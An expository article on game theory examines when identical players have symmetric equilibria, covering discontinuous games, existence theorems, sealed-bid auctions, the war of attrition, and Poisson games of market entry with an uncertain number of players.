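With three candidates, whether a symmetric equilibrium exists depends on what the candidates want. If they want as many votes as possible, whether or not they win, there is one, which Avner Shaked found in 1982 for three firms choosing locations. Each candidate picks a position uniformly at random between 1/4 and 3/4. When the other two do this, every position in that range gives a candidate a third of the votes on average.

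### Continuous payoffs and a missing limit

Payoffs are discontinuous in all of these games. Rachmilevitch (2023), in a paper with the same main title as Fey's, constructs two-player games with continuous payoffs and non-compact action sets that have no symmetric equilibrium, even in mixed strategies.

A small change to Fey's second game gives an example of this kind. Each player either names a number that is at least 0 and less than 1, or presses a button. The button counts as 1, and if both players press it, both get 0. This is the same game with one action renamed, so the same proof rules out a symmetric equilibrium. But no sequence of numbers approaches the button, so the payoffs no longer jump. The action set is now not compact, because the sequence 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on has no limit in it.

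The failure therefore has the same cause in both versions. Players want to get as close as possible to a best choice that stops being best if both reach it. Whether continuity or compactness fails depends on whether the modeller treats that choice as the limit of the others.

### What the existence theorems require

A symmetric game with compact action sets and continuous payoffs always has a symmetric mixed equilibrium. Fey cites several papers, including a 2006 paper by Johannes Becker and Damian Damianov, for results of this kind and for extensions to some discontinuous games.

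One way to prove the continuous case is to restrict the players to finer and finer grids of actions. By Nash's theorem, the game on each grid has a symmetric equilibrium. Because the action set is compact, some sequence of these equilibrium strategies approaches a limit, and because payoffs are continuous, their payoffs approach the payoffs at that limit. A deviation that was unprofitable on all the fine grids is therefore unprofitable at the limit. The last step fails in Fey's second game, because the payoffs approach 1 but the payoff at the limit is 0.

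Many economic models have jumps, because a firm that charges slightly less than its rival can take the whole market. In 1986 Dasgupta and Maskin proved that mixed equilibria still exist under three conditions, which Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *All Games Have Equilibria*, review. Roughly, they are:

- **Jumps are rare.** For any action a player takes, only a few specific actions by a rival cause a jump, as when two firms charge the same price.
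- **The total does not drop.** The sum of all players' payoffs never falls suddenly at a limit.
- **Jumps do not favour staying put.** A player whose payoff jumps at some action can do at least about as well by moving slightly to one side.

Fey's second game breaks the condition on the total because the total is close to 2 near (1, 1) but 0 at (1, 1). Ville's game and Fey's first game satisfy that condition, but their payoffs jump at too many points. A player who moves from just below 1 to exactly 1 goes from winning to losing against every number between 0 and the first choice.

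Jumps are also too common for the theorem to apply to the election when candidates care only about winning. The outcome changes wherever the two leading candidates tie, and whether they tie depends on all three positions. When candidates care about votes instead, jumps occur only where two of them share a position, so the theorem applies.

*On the Existence of Pure and Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibria* (Reny, 1999) replaces these conditions with a single one, better-reply security. It requires that, whenever strategies approach a profile that is not an equilibrium and payoffs approach some limit, some player has a strategy that gives them more than their limit payoff, even if the others deviate slightly from the profile. For symmetric equilibria, the condition only needs to hold at profiles in which everyone uses the same strategy.

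Both of Fey's games fail this test when both players choose 1. In the first game, if both players choose the same number just below 1 and that number approaches 1, they draw at every step, so the limit payoff is 0. No strategy can guarantee more than 0, because any fixed strategy loses almost every time to a rival who chooses a number close enough to 1. In the second game, the limit payoff is 1, the highest possible payoff.

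To apply Reny's theorem to mixed equilibria, we have to check its condition for mixed strategies as well. Carmona (2003), in *On the Existence of Equilibria in Discontinuous Games*, points out that a related condition, payoff security, can hold for pure strategies but fail for mixed ones.

| Game | Compact action set | Continuous payoffs | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ville's game | Yes | No | None |
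| Fey's first game | Yes | No | Only asymmetric |
| Fey's second game | Yes | No, at one point | Only asymmetric |
| The same game with a button | No | Yes | Only asymmetric |
| Three candidates who want to win | Yes | No | Only asymmetric |
| Three candidates who want votes | Yes | No | At least one symmetric |

### A recent theorem that is too broad

*Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studies a family of games that resembles the election. Each player chooses a position, a target is drawn at random, and the closest player wins, with ties shared equally. Examples include shops competing for the nearest customers and forecasters competing for a single prize.

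For example, suppose three forecasters know that an event has a 60% chance of happening, and the most accurate forecast wins. If all three report 60%, each wins with probability 1/3. A forecaster who reported 100% instead would win whenever the event happened, with probability 0.6. The paper's formula gives a symmetric equilibrium in which each forecaster reports 100% with probability 0.8 and 0% with probability 0.2. As the number of forecasters grows, the probability of reporting 100% approaches 0.6, so the reports together reveal the true chance, although no single report does.

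To show that symmetric equilibria exist, Frongillo and colleagues prove a more general theorem. As they state it, every symmetric constant-sum game whose actions form a compact Hausdorff space, such as the numbers from 0 to 1, has a symmetric mixed equilibrium. The theorem has no condition on payoffs, so Ville's game and the election with three candidates who want to win are both counterexamples.

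An even simpler counterexample has two players who each choose a number from 0 to 1. A player's score is the number they choose, except that choosing 1 scores 0. Each player's payoff is their own score minus the other's. Every number below 1 is worse than a slightly higher one, and 1 is worse than 0.5, so no action is a best reply. Khan and colleagues describe a more elaborate game with the same property.

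The mistake in the proof is that the player sees what the others have changed to and then copies it. Reny's condition requires a single strategy that does well against every small change by the others. Copying guarantees an equal share of the total, but the player needs a different strategy for each change.

The paper also claims that its own games have symmetric equilibria for any number of players, provided the set of positions is finite or compact Hausdorff. This is also false in the compact case, because the paper allows any measure of distance, including a discontinuous one. Suppose there are three equally likely targets, and positions A, B and C are each at distance 0 from a different target and 3 from the other two. Players can also choose any number t from 0 to 1, which is at distance 2 − t from every target if t < 1 and at distance 4 if t = 1.

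A player who chooses a number just below 1 is then almost certain to win any target whose own position is empty. What happens depends on how many players there are:

- **Two players.** Such a number wins with a probability of at least about 2/3 against any strategy. Both players would need at least 2/3 in an equilibrium, so there is none.
- **Three players.** One player at each of A, B and C is an equilibrium. Each wins with probability 1/3, which a number below 1 only equals, and moving to a rival's position gives 5/18. But if all three use the same strategy, a number just below 1 wins with a probability of at least about 4/9, so there is no symmetric equilibrium.
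- **Five or more players.** Everyone can choose among A, B and C with equal probability. With five players, each wins with probability 1/5, and a number below 1 wins with probability (2/3)⁴, or about 0.198.

The paper's results for large numbers of players do not depend on the faulty proof. If players can choose only positions closest to some target, such as A, B and C, the game is finite and has a symmetric equilibrium by Nash's theorem. The paper's estimates show that with enough players, somebody almost always occupies each of these positions, so nobody gains by moving elsewhere. Symmetric equilibria also exist for any number of players when the set of locations is finite. With few players and infinitely many positions, existence needs another proof, although this counterexample does not apply to ordinary distances, which are continuous.

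### Strategies just below 1

Khan and colleagues restore equilibrium by allowing more mixed strategies. Under the usual rules of probability, if a series of intervals shrinks until nothing is left, their probabilities must shrink to zero. Khan and colleagues drop this requirement and ask only that the probabilities of finitely many non-overlapping sets add up to the probability of their union. A player can then, in effect, choose "just below 1" by putting probability 1 on every interval that runs up to 1 but excludes it, however short, and probability 0 on each individual number.

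With these strategies, every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium, in the sense that no player gains by switching to any single action. The proof uses nonstandard analysis, a branch of mathematics with infinitely small numbers, to replace each action set with a hyperfinite set. This set contains every ordinary action and others infinitely close to them, but it obeys the same formal rules as a finite set, so Nash's theorem applies.

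The same argument can restore symmetry, because Nash's result on symmetric equilibria also carries over if we give identical players the same hyperfinite set. In Fey's second game, both players then choose just below 1 and each gets 1, as in the asymmetric equilibria. In the first game, they also choose just below 1, but they draw and each gets 0, although each would get 1 if one chose 0 and the other 1.

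The outcome of Ville's game depends on whether the players have the same set. If one player's set contains a number closer to 1 than any in the other's, that player always wins. Khan and colleagues find a similar effect in a game by Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe, in which two sides divide their forces between two battlefields and one side starts with an advantage. The other side's payoff is 0.4 if both have the same hyperfinite set, but 1/3 if the favoured side can get closer to an even split. Khan and colleagues conclude that an infinite game is incomplete until the modeller specifies which large finite games it stands for.

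When players have infinitely many actions, they can use the same strategy and still get different payoffs. In a game that Abraham Wald described in 1945, two players each name a whole number, and the player with the larger number wins 1 from the other. If both use the same strategy, and it gives every individual number probability 0, the rules do not determine how likely the first player is to win. Khan and colleagues show that any split of the payoffs from (1, −1) to (−1, 1) is consistent with equilibrium. Even a player who always loses cannot gain by naming a particular number, because the other player's number is almost certain to be larger.

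Nobody can carry out such a strategy by naming an actual number, and in Ville's game no ordinary strategies come close to an equilibrium. The result is more useful for describing games with a very fine but finite set of choices, such as prices in cents. If the players in Fey's first game can use only two decimal places, the only symmetric equilibrium is for both to choose 0.99. This equilibrium is also stable, because a player who switches to any other number loses 1 instead of drawing.

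## Identical bidders in auctions

Payoffs jump in an auction because a bid slightly above a rival's wins the prize and a bid slightly below it doesn't. In some games with jumps, identical players have no symmetric equilibrium, but in a standard sealed-bid auction, identical bidders usually must use the same strategy in equilibrium. Whether they must depends largely on what the winner pays.

### The same rule, different bids

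An equilibrium is symmetric if all bidders use the same rule for turning their private values into bids, so that equal values produce equal bids.

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Suppose there are two bidders whose values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Let s be a common rule under which bids rise with value. A bidder with value v could also make the bid that the rule prescribes for some other value z. That bid wins whenever the rival's value is below z, which happens with probability z, so the expected payoff is

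(v − s(z)) × z.

In equilibrium, this must be highest at z = v. Setting the slope to zero there gives

v = s(v) + v·s′(v).

The right-hand side is the slope of v·s(v), so v·s(v) = v²/2 and s(v) = v/2. Each bidder bids half their value. With a value of 0.6, for example, a bidder offers 0.3, wins with probability 0.6 and expects to gain 0.18. Bidding either 0.2 or 0.4 would reduce the expected gain to 0.16.

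With n bidders, each one's equilibrium bid is (n − 1)/n times their value, according to *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (2016). If there are ten bidders, each would bid 90% of their value.

### Why first-price bidders cannot use different rules

Suppose Alice and Bob use different bidding rules, both continuous and increasing. Then over some range of values, one of them, say Alice, bids more than the other would with the same value. Throughout that range, Alice beats Bob even when his value is slightly above hers, so she wins more often than he does at the same value.

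When a bidder's value rises by a small amount, their expected payoff rises by that amount times their probability of winning. Changing the bid in response has almost no effect on the payoff, because the bid was already optimal. Alice's payoff therefore grows more than Bob's over the range.

But the two bidders' payoffs are equal at both ends of the interval, so one payoff cannot have grown more than the other across it. If an end is strictly between 0 and 1, their bids coincide there, so they win equally often and pay the same. At a value of 0, both payoffs are zero. At a value of 1, they must bid the same amount, since whoever bid more could lower that bid a little and still be certain to win.

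Shuchi Chawla and Jason Hartline proved in 2013 that this conclusion holds for any number of bidders whose values are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. For more than two bidders, the proof compares a pair of them and treats the highest bid among the others as a random minimum price.

Other theorems reach the same conclusion under different conditions and also cover bidders who are not identical. Maskin and Riley (2003), in *Uniqueness of equilibrium in sealed high-bid auctions*, allow bidders to be risk-averse. They assume that values are independent, have an upper limit, and equal the lowest possible value with positive probability. The last condition is mild, because a seller can satisfy it by setting a minimum price just above the lowest value. With three or more bidders, they also assume that bidders with higher values are no more risk-averse than those with lower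 values.

In *Uniqueness of the equilibrium in first-price auctions*, Lebrun (2006) requires the logarithm of the probability that a value is below v to be strictly concave at the lower end of the range. For uniform values between 0 and 1, this logarithm is log v, which meets the condition.

Maskin and Riley's proof relies on the upper limit on values, which forces the two highest bids to be equal. They conjecture that a first-price auction has a continuum of asymmetric equilibria if values have no upper limit.

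### Paying the second-highest bid

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidding your true value is then at least as good as any other bid, whatever your rival does. Bidding more changes the result only when your rival's bid is above your value, so you win at a loss, and bidding less changes it only when your rival's bid is below your value, so you miss a profit.

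There is a symmetric equilibrium in which everyone bids their value. There is also an asymmetric equilibrium in which Alice bids 1 and Bob bids 0, whatever their values. Alice wins and pays nothing, so she cannot do better. Bob could win only by bidding at least 1, and he would then pay 1, which is at least as much as the prize is worth to him.

| | Alice's average gain | Bob's average gain | Seller's average revenue |
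|---|---|---|---|
| **Second price, both bid their value** | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| **Second price, Alice bids 1 and Bob bids 0** | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| **First price, both bid half their value** | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

The asymmetric equilibrium relies on weakly dominated strategies. A strategy is weakly dominated if another is never worse and is sometimes better. If Alice's value is 0.6, bidding 1 is weakly dominated by bidding 0.6, because the two bids give the same result unless Bob bids more than 0.6, in which case Alice would lose money by bidding 1. Bob's bid of 0 is weakly dominated by bidding his value, because he would miss a profit if Alice bid less than that. If we remove all weakly dominated strategies, only truthful bidding remains.

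This is a good reason to dismiss the equilibrium, because neither bidder gains anything from a dominated bid and each takes a risk if the other makes a mistake. The problem doesn't arise in a first-price auction, because Alice would have to pay her bid of 1 and so could not deter Bob for free.

### A prize worth the same to both bidders

Now suppose the prize is worth the same to both bidders, but each knows only part of its value. Bidder 1 sees a signal x, bidder 2 sees a signal y, and the prize is worth x + y. Klemperer (1997), in *Almost Common Value Auctions*, uses a classroom version called the Wallet Game, in which the signals are the amounts of money in two people's wallets.

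In a second-price auction, it is an equilibrium for each bidder to bid twice their own signal. It is also an equilibrium for bidder 1 to bid (1 + k)x and bidder 2 to bid (1 + 1/k)y, where x and y are their signals and k is any positive number.

To check this, suppose bidder 1 wins. The price is (1 + 1/k)y, so the gain is

x + y − (1 + 1/k)y = x − y/k,

which is positive exactly when y < kx. Bidder 1's bid is the higher one when (1 + k)x > (1 + 1/k)y, which is also exactly when y < kx. Bidder 1 therefore wins whenever winning is profitable and loses whenever it isn't. If bidder 2 wins, the gain is y − kx, so the same is true of bidder 2. Neither would want to change their bid even after learning the other's signal.

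At k = 1, both bid twice their signal. At k = 4, bidder 1 bids 5x and bidder 2 bids only 1.25y. If x is 0.2 and y is 0.7, for instance, the bids are 1 and 0.875, so the bidder with the much lower signal wins. When the signals are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the averages are:

| | k = 1 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Bidder 1's chance of winning** | 50% | 87.5% |
| **Bidder 1's average gain** | 0.167 | 0.385 |
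| **Bidder 2's average gain** | 0.167 | 0.042 |
| **Seller's average revenue** | 0.667 | 0.573 |

Bidder 1 gains more than nine times as much as bidder 2 at k = 4, although the auction rules favour neither. Bidder 2 bids cautiously because bidder 1 bids aggressively. Winning against an aggressive rival means the rival's signal was very low, so the prize is worth less.

Removing weakly dominated strategies does not restore equality this time. A bidder with signal x knows that the prize is worth between x and x + 1, so only bids outside that range are weakly dominated. At k = 4, bidder 1's bid of 5x is above the range when x is above 1/4. But bidder 1 can bid x + 1 in those cases and still win, since bidder 2 never bids more than 1.25. Bidder 2 still has no reason to outbid bidder 1, because winning would mean paying x + 1 for a prize worth at most that. The outcome is therefore as unequal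 as before, even though neither bidder uses a weakly dominated strategy.

Maskin and Riley credit Milgrom (1981) with discovering a continuum of equilibria in open ascending auctions of this kind, in *Rational Expectations, Information Acquisition, and Competitive Bidding*. With two bidders, such an auction works like a second-price auction, since the price stops rising when one of them drops out.

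A tiny difference between the bidders can remove nearly all these equilibria and leave a very unequal outcome. Suppose the prize is worth 0.01 more to bidder 1. If the two bids can tie, both bidders must be indifferent about winning at that price, which is impossible when one values the prize slightly more. So if both use continuous, increasing rules, their bids never tie and bidder 1 must always win. For example, bidder 2 might bid only y while bidder 1 bids more than the prize could be worth to bidder 2. The seller then gets 1/2 on average instead of 2/3.

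Klemperer uses this effect to explain why even a slight advantage can greatly lower the price in takeover battles and radio frequency auctions. But Umbhauer (2015), in *Almost common value auctions and discontinuous equilibria*, says that experiments have not reproduced the effect, and shows that other equilibria exist if bidding strategies can be discontinuous.

In a first-price auction for the same prize, each bidder's equilibrium bid is their own signal. If bidder 2 does this, a bid of b by bidder 1 wins when y < b. In those cases y averages b/2, so the expected gain is (x + b/2 − b)b, which is highest at b = x. The seller again gets 2/3 on average. McAdams (2007), in *Uniqueness in symmetric first-price auctions with affiliation*, proves that a first-price auction with identical risk-averse bidders has only one equilibrium in which bids rise with signals, even if the value of the prize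 depends on everyone's signal. So paying your own bid rules out aggressive and passive roles here too. (These results assume that bidders know how many rivals they have. *Bidding in Common-Value Auctions with an Unknown Number of Competitors* (2022) shows that a common-value auction may otherwise have more than one symmetric equilibrium.)

### Waiting for a rival to give up

Maskin and Riley's other example of aggressive and passive roles is the war of attrition, which John Riley analysed in 1980. Two players compete for a prize, and each pays 1 per unit of time until one gives up and the other takes the prize. As in a second-price auction, the loser's choice determines how much the winner pays, but here the loser pays that amount too.

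Suppose the prize's values to the two players are private, independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A strategy is a rule that says how long to wait for each value. Let a and b be the values at which players 1 and 2 give up at a particular moment. Player 1 with value a must be indifferent between quitting now and waiting slightly longer. The extra cost must therefore equal the chance that player 2 quits in that time, multiplied by a. The matching condition for player 2 gives

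a × b′/(1 − b) = 1 and b × a′/(1 − a) = 1,

where a′ and b′ are the speeds at which these values rise over time. The two conditions together imply that

b/(1 − b) = k × a/(1 − a)

for some constant k. Every positive k gives an equilibrium, and only k = 1 is symmetric. In that equilibrium, a player with value v waits for −ln(1 − v) − v, which is 0.19 when v is 0.5.

At k = 4, player 1 is more aggressive and, with a value of 0.5, waits as long as player 2 would with a value of 0.8. Player 1 wins 72% of the time and gains 0.290 on average, while player 2 gains 0.072. In the symmetric equilibrium, each gains 0.167. Player 1 gains more as k increases, which fits Riley's finding that greater aggression brings a higher payoff.

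These asymmetric equilibria exist because waiting times have no upper limit. In a first-price auction, both bidders must have the same maximum bid. Here, players with values close to 1 wait an extremely long time whatever k is, so no such condition links the two players' waiting rules at the highest values.

Suppose each player has a tiny chance of being someone who will never give up. The ordinary players then all quit by some finite time. The most patient ordinary players on both sides must quit at the same moment, because nobody would keep waiting once the opponent is certain never to leave. This is the missing condition, and only the symmetric equilibrium satisfies it.

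### When one bidder's value is a clue to the other's

In the auctions so far, a bidder's private information reveals nothing about a rival's. If values are correlated, a bidder who values the prize highly may face stronger or weaker competition than one who doesn't.

Economists usually assume that values are affiliated, which roughly means that a higher value for one bidder makes higher values for the others more likely. McAdams's theorem covers this case. *On the Existence of Pure Strategy Monotone Equilibria in Asymmetric First-Price Auctions* (Reny and Zamir, 2004) shows that with affiliated signals, an equilibrium with increasing rules exists even when the bidders are not identical.

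Without affiliation, a symmetric increasing equilibrium may not exist. De Castro (2012), in *Correlation of Types in Bayesian Games*, finds exact conditions for distributions on a grid. The range of values is divided into k equal intervals, and a bidder's exact position within an interval gives no further clue about the rival. For such a distribution, only one rule could be a symmetric increasing equilibrium. If bidders are risk-neutral and the lowest value is 0, it is

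s(x) = x − ∫₀ˣ exp(−∫ₐˣ f(t|t)/F(t|t) dt) da.

Here F(t|t) is the probability that the highest rival value is below t when the bidder's own value is t, and f(t|t) is the corresponding density. The remaining question is whether any bidder would gain by bidding as if they had a different value.

A two-interval example shows how the rule can fail. Suppose each bidder is equally likely to have a value in the lower half, from 0 to 0.5, or the upper half, from 0.5 to 1. Values are uniform within each half, but the two bidders' values fall in different halves three times out of four. De Castro's formula gives a bid of x/2 in the lower half and (1 + 2x²)/(4 + 4x) in the upper half, so the highest bid is 0.375.

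Under the only candidate rule, a bidder with a value of 0.5, at the top of the lower half, bids 0.25. This bid wins only a quarter of the time, for an expected gain of 0.0625. Bidding 0.375 would win every time and gain 0.125, so the rule fails and no symmetric increasing equilibrium exists. Bidders with low values expect strong rivals and want to bid high, while those with high values expect weak rivals and bid low. If the bidders are in the *same* half three times out of four, the corresponding rule is an equilibrium.

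In principle, the test requires comparing every possible value with every other. For two risk-neutral bidders, De Castro reduces this to fewer than 3(k² + k) comparisons, where k is the number of intervals, or fewer than 18 with two intervals. With more bidders, the test also requires solving polynomial equations numerically. The method is limited to grid distributions, but these can approximate any distribution as closely as we like. When the test fails, a pure equilibrium still exists in which bids rise with value within each interval, though not from one interval to the next.

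### When bids come in steps

Real bids come in steps, such as whole cents. In the uniform example with independent values, suppose bids must be multiples of 1/4 and a coin toss settles ties. In the symmetric equilibrium, bidders with values below 1/3 bid 0 and those with values above 1/3 bid 1/4. A bidder with a value of exactly 1/3 has an expected payoff of 1/18 from either bid.

When bids come from a finite set, an increasing bidding rule can be described by a list of the values at which the bid jumps, like the 1/3 here. Athey (2001), in *Single Crossing Properties and the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria in Games*, applies Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to such lists. Her main condition is that when everyone else uses a non-decreasing rule, a player with a higher private type has at least as much reason to choose a higher action. She then extends the argument to games with a continuum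 of actions, including first-price auctions, by making the gaps between allowed actions smaller and smaller.

If values also come from a finite list, a pure equilibrium may not exist. Suppose two bidders each have a value of 0 with probability 0.7 and a value of 10 with probability 0.3, and bids must be whole numbers. A bidder with a value of 0 bids 0. The table shows the expected payoff of a bidder with a value of 10, given what the rival would bid if its value were also 10.

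| | Rival would bid 1 | Rival would bid 2 | Rival would bid 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bid 1** | 7.65 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| **Bid 2** | 8 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| **Bid 3** | 7 | 7 | 5.95 |

The best reply to 1 is 2, the best reply to 2 is 3, and the best reply to 3 is 1, which wins only if the rival's value is 0. No two bids are best replies to each other, and including bids of 0 or above 3 doesn't change that, so there is no pure equilibrium, symmetric or asymmetric. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, a bidder with a value of 10 bids 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of about 22%, 39% and 39%.

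Filos-Ratsikas, Hollender and colleagues (2024), in *On the Computation of Equilibria in Discrete First-Price Auctions*, prove that some auctions with two identical bidders and two possible values have no pure equilibrium, even if bidders ignore small gains. On a scale where the highest possible value is 1, these auctions have no pure ε-equilibrium for any ε below 1/72. But if values are independent and come from the same distribution, there is always a symmetric mixed equilibrium in which a bidder with a higher value never bids less than one with a lower value.

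| Values | Bids | Symmetric equilibrium that exists |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Continuous | Pure, with bids that rise with value |
| Continuous | Finite list | Pure, with bids that rise in steps |
| Finite list | Finite list | Mixed, and sometimes no pure one |

The mixed and pure equilibria are closely related, as in Harsanyi's account of firms with slightly different costs. If the high value in the example varies slightly around 10, bidders in the lowest 22% of this narrow range can bid 1, the next 39% can bid 2, and the rest can bid 3. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues use this link to translate results about one kind of auction into results about the other.

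Identical bidders also make equilibria easier to compute. Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Symmetric First-Price Auctions*, give the first efficient method for continuous values and a finite list of bids. It starts with a guess at the equilibrium payoff of a bidder with the highest possible value, then computes the jump points from highest to lowest. If the lowest jump point is not zero, the guess was wrong and the method repeats with another. Earlier proofs that the problem is computationally hard all involve bidders with different beliefs, correlated values or unusual rules for ties.

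Requiring bids to be in fixed steps can also create additional equilibria. If both bidders are known to value the prize at 10 and bids must be whole numbers, then in equilibrium both can bid 8, both can bid 9 or both can bid 10. If bids can be any amount, both must bid 10.

Ahunbay and Bichler (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Bayesian Coarse Correlated Equilibria*, ask whether automated bidders would learn the symmetric equilibrium. They study no-regret algorithms, which in the long run do about as well on average as the best fixed rule would have. In an all-pay auction, where losers also pay their bids, a bidder that learns by playing against copies of its own strategy ends up close to the equilibrium. It gets closer as the steps become finer.

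In a first-price auction, they can guarantee this only if lower values are more common than higher ones, or if the algorithm considers only rules under which bids strictly rise with value. Otherwise, bidders with high values may settle on the same low bids, so the seller gets less than in equilibrium. Even a normal distribution violates the condition on values.

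## Entry and voting when nobody knows who the other players are

Most of the asymmetric equilibria so far depend on players knowing who has which role. If Alice always bids 1 and Bob always bids 0, Bob has to know that his rival is Alice. People often don't know who the other players are. A new online shop may have no list of its competitors, and a voter cannot name everyone else who is deciding whether to vote. Some models of these situations therefore leave out the players' names, so players of the same type must use the same strategy.

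### Five players who know one another

Five identical players decide simultaneously whether to enter a market. An entrant earns 3, minus 2 for each other entrant, and a player who stays out gets 0.

In a pure equilibrium, exactly two players enter. Each earns 1, and a third entrant would lose 1. There are ten ways to choose two players out of five, so there are ten pure equilibria.

In the type-symmetric equilibrium, every player enters with the same probability p. Each player then expects 4p other entrants, so the expected payoff from entering is 3 − 8p, which is zero at p = 3/8.

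Other equilibria mix the two patterns. In the crowding game with eight players, for example, player 1 can always enter while the others each enter with probability 1/6. Each of those four expects 1 + 3 × 1/6 = 1.5 rivals, so the average payoff from entering is again zero. In 80 of the 81 equilibria, some players use different strategies from others.

### A random number of players

Now suppose the number of players follows a Poisson distribution with mean 4. The probability of exactly k players is e⁻⁴ × 4ᵏ/k!, which is about 2% for no players, 20% for four and 16% for five. The players have no names or numbers, and each learns only that they are in the game.

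A plan such as "players 1 and 2 enter" is no longer possible, because a strategy can depend only on a player's type and here there is only one type. If each player enters with probability p, each expects 4p other entrants, so the payoff from entering is again 3 − 8p. Everyone would want to enter if p were below 3/8, and nobody would if it were above, so p = 3/8 is the only equilibrium.

It may seem odd that a player expects four others when the average number of players is only four. The reason is that being in the game is evidence that the game is large. If γₙ is the probability of n players and λ is the average number, a player should believe that there are n players in total with probability

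nγₙ/λ.

The formula includes the factor n because a game with n players has n people in it who could be making this calculation. For the Poisson distribution with mean 4, the formula gives e⁻⁴ × 4ⁿ⁻¹/(n − 1)!, which is the probability an outsider assigns to there being n − 1 players. A player therefore has the same beliefs about the number of other players as an outsider has about the total number of players. For instance, an outsider's probability that nobody is playing and a player's probability that nobody else is playing are both about 2%.

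Myerson (1998), in *Population uncertainty and Poisson games*, calls this property environmental equivalence. It doesn't hold when there are always five players, because an outsider then counts five while each player counts four others. As a result, the two versions of the game look different from outside, even though players in both enter with probability 3/8 and expect 1.5 other entrants:

| Number of entrants | Five known players | Poisson number with mean 4 |
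|---|---|---|
| **0** | 9.5% | 22.3% |
| **1** | 28.6% | 33.5% |
| **2** | 34.3% | 25.1% |
| **3** | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| **4 or more** | 6.9% | 6.6% |

In the first-price auction with uniform values, people bid more when they believe they face more rivals, so a seller could profit by inventing bidders. *Identity-Compatible Auctions* (Zeng, 2025) shows that a first-price auction with a suitable minimum price prevents this if the seller conceals the number of bidders. Invented bidders then don't change what real bidders believe, and the winner pays their own bid either way.

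### Why equal types must use equal strategies

Myerson argues that when players know only how many people of each type there might be, two people of the same type have no commonly known feature that could lead others to expect different behaviour from them. In a passage that Zeng quotes, he concludes that "population uncertainty forces us to treat players symmetrically".

Even in a game with only two players, it matters what they know about each other. *Exchangeable Equilibria, Part I* (2013) contrasts a game between two people known to be named Alice and Bob with one between people at a conference, who sit in separate rooms and each choose an action against another attendee. Alice and Bob could both expect Alice to enter and Bob to stay out. The conference attendees have no basis for such an expectation, because they know nothing that distinguishes their opponent from themselves.

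Myerson builds equal treatment into the definition of equilibrium. De Sinopoli, Ferraris and Meroni (2026), in *Group size as selection device*, summarise it as follows. A strategy function σ gives each type t a probability σₜ(a) of choosing each action a. If a share qₜ of players are of type t, the probability that a randomly selected player chooses a is

τ(a) = Σ qₜσₜ(a),

where the sum is over all types. With an average of n players, the number who choose a is then Poisson with mean nτ(a), and it is independent of how many choose any other action. The strategy function is an equilibrium if, given these numbers, each type uses only actions that give it the highest expected payoff.

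In the entry game, the number of entrants is Poisson with mean 1.5, and the number who stay out is Poisson with mean 2.5. The two numbers are independent, so an observer who sees many entrants learns nothing about how many players stayed out. In a game known to have five players, by contrast, an observer who sees four entrants knows that one player stayed out. Myerson proves that Poisson games are the only games with an uncertain population that have both this independence and environmental equivalence.

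Symmetry is required here for a different reason than it was for firms choosing output. Two firms without fixed costs had to produce the same amount because any unequal pair of outputs gave one of them a reason to change. In a Poisson game, players of the same type must use the same strategy because the model has no way to describe them using different ones. This is a good assumption when players cannot tell one another apart, but it is not evidence that unequal roles would be unstable if they could.

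### Several equilibria and several rivals

A game can still have more than one equilibrium when players don't know who the others are. In an example by De Sinopoli, Ferraris and Meroni, people decide whether to subscribe to an online platform for practising a foreign language. Staying out is worth 0.6. Subscribing is worth 1 if at least one other person subscribes and 0 otherwise. One person in seven always subscribes, one in seven never does, and the rest are undecided.

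If the average number of people is 4, there are three equilibria: all the undecided people subscribe, none of them do, or each does with probability 0.12. Within each equilibrium, the undecided people all use the same strategy, but the theory doesn't determine which equilibrium they play. The three economists show that only one equilibrium remains if people have a slightly imprecise estimate of the average instead of knowing it exactly. In this example, undecided people then subscribe when their estimate is above about 2.

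Uncertainty about the number of players can also change what identical players do. In the entry game, each rival lowers an entrant's payoff by the same amount, so only the average number of rivals matters. This isn't true for firms when the price cannot fall below zero. *Poisson–Cournot games* (De Sinopoli, Künstler and colleagues, 2022) studies identical firms with no costs that sell at a price of 1 minus total output, or zero if total output exceeds 1. If the number of firms is known to be n, each produces 1/(n + 1).

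| Average number of firms | Output per firm if that number is certain | Output per firm if the number is Poisson |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1/2 | 2/5 |
| **2** | 1/3 | 5/16 or 3/8 |
| **3 or more (n)** | 1/(n + 1) | Always more than 1/(n + 1) |

Uncertainty about the number of firms has two opposing effects on how much each firm produces. A firm in the market expects more rivals than it would if the number were fixed, which is a reason to produce less. But if there are many rivals, the price is zero whatever the firm does, so it may as well choose the larger output that is best when there are few. When the average number of firms is three or more, the second effect is always stronger.

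### Colours that change no payoffs

Suppose each player in the Poisson entry game is independently red with probability 3/8 and blue otherwise. Players see only their own colour, which has no effect on payoffs. Red players enter and blue players stay out.

A player of either colour then expects 4 × 3/8 = 1.5 other entrants. The expected payoff from entering is 3 − 2 × 1.5 = 0, so red players are willing to enter and blue players are willing to stay out. The number of entrants is Poisson with mean 1.5, the same distribution as when all players enter with probability 3/8.

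Other patterns are also equilibria. If half the players are red, for example, red players can enter with probability 3/4 while blue players never enter, or red players can enter with probability 1/4 while blue players enter with probability 1/2. The average probability of entry must be 3/8, so the number of entrants has the same distribution in every equilibrium. Myerson proves that in any Poisson game, splitting a type by a label that doesn't affect payoffs doesn't change the overall patterns of actions that can occur in equilibrium.

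By the exchange test, red and blue players are the same type, so an equilibrium in which only red players enter is asymmetric. If we instead include colour in the definition of a type, the same equilibrium is type-symmetric. Myerson's result means that including colour has no effect on the model's predictions about entry. An economist predicting how many firms will enter can therefore leave out logos, founders' birthdays and other private details that might influence a firm's decision without affecting profits.

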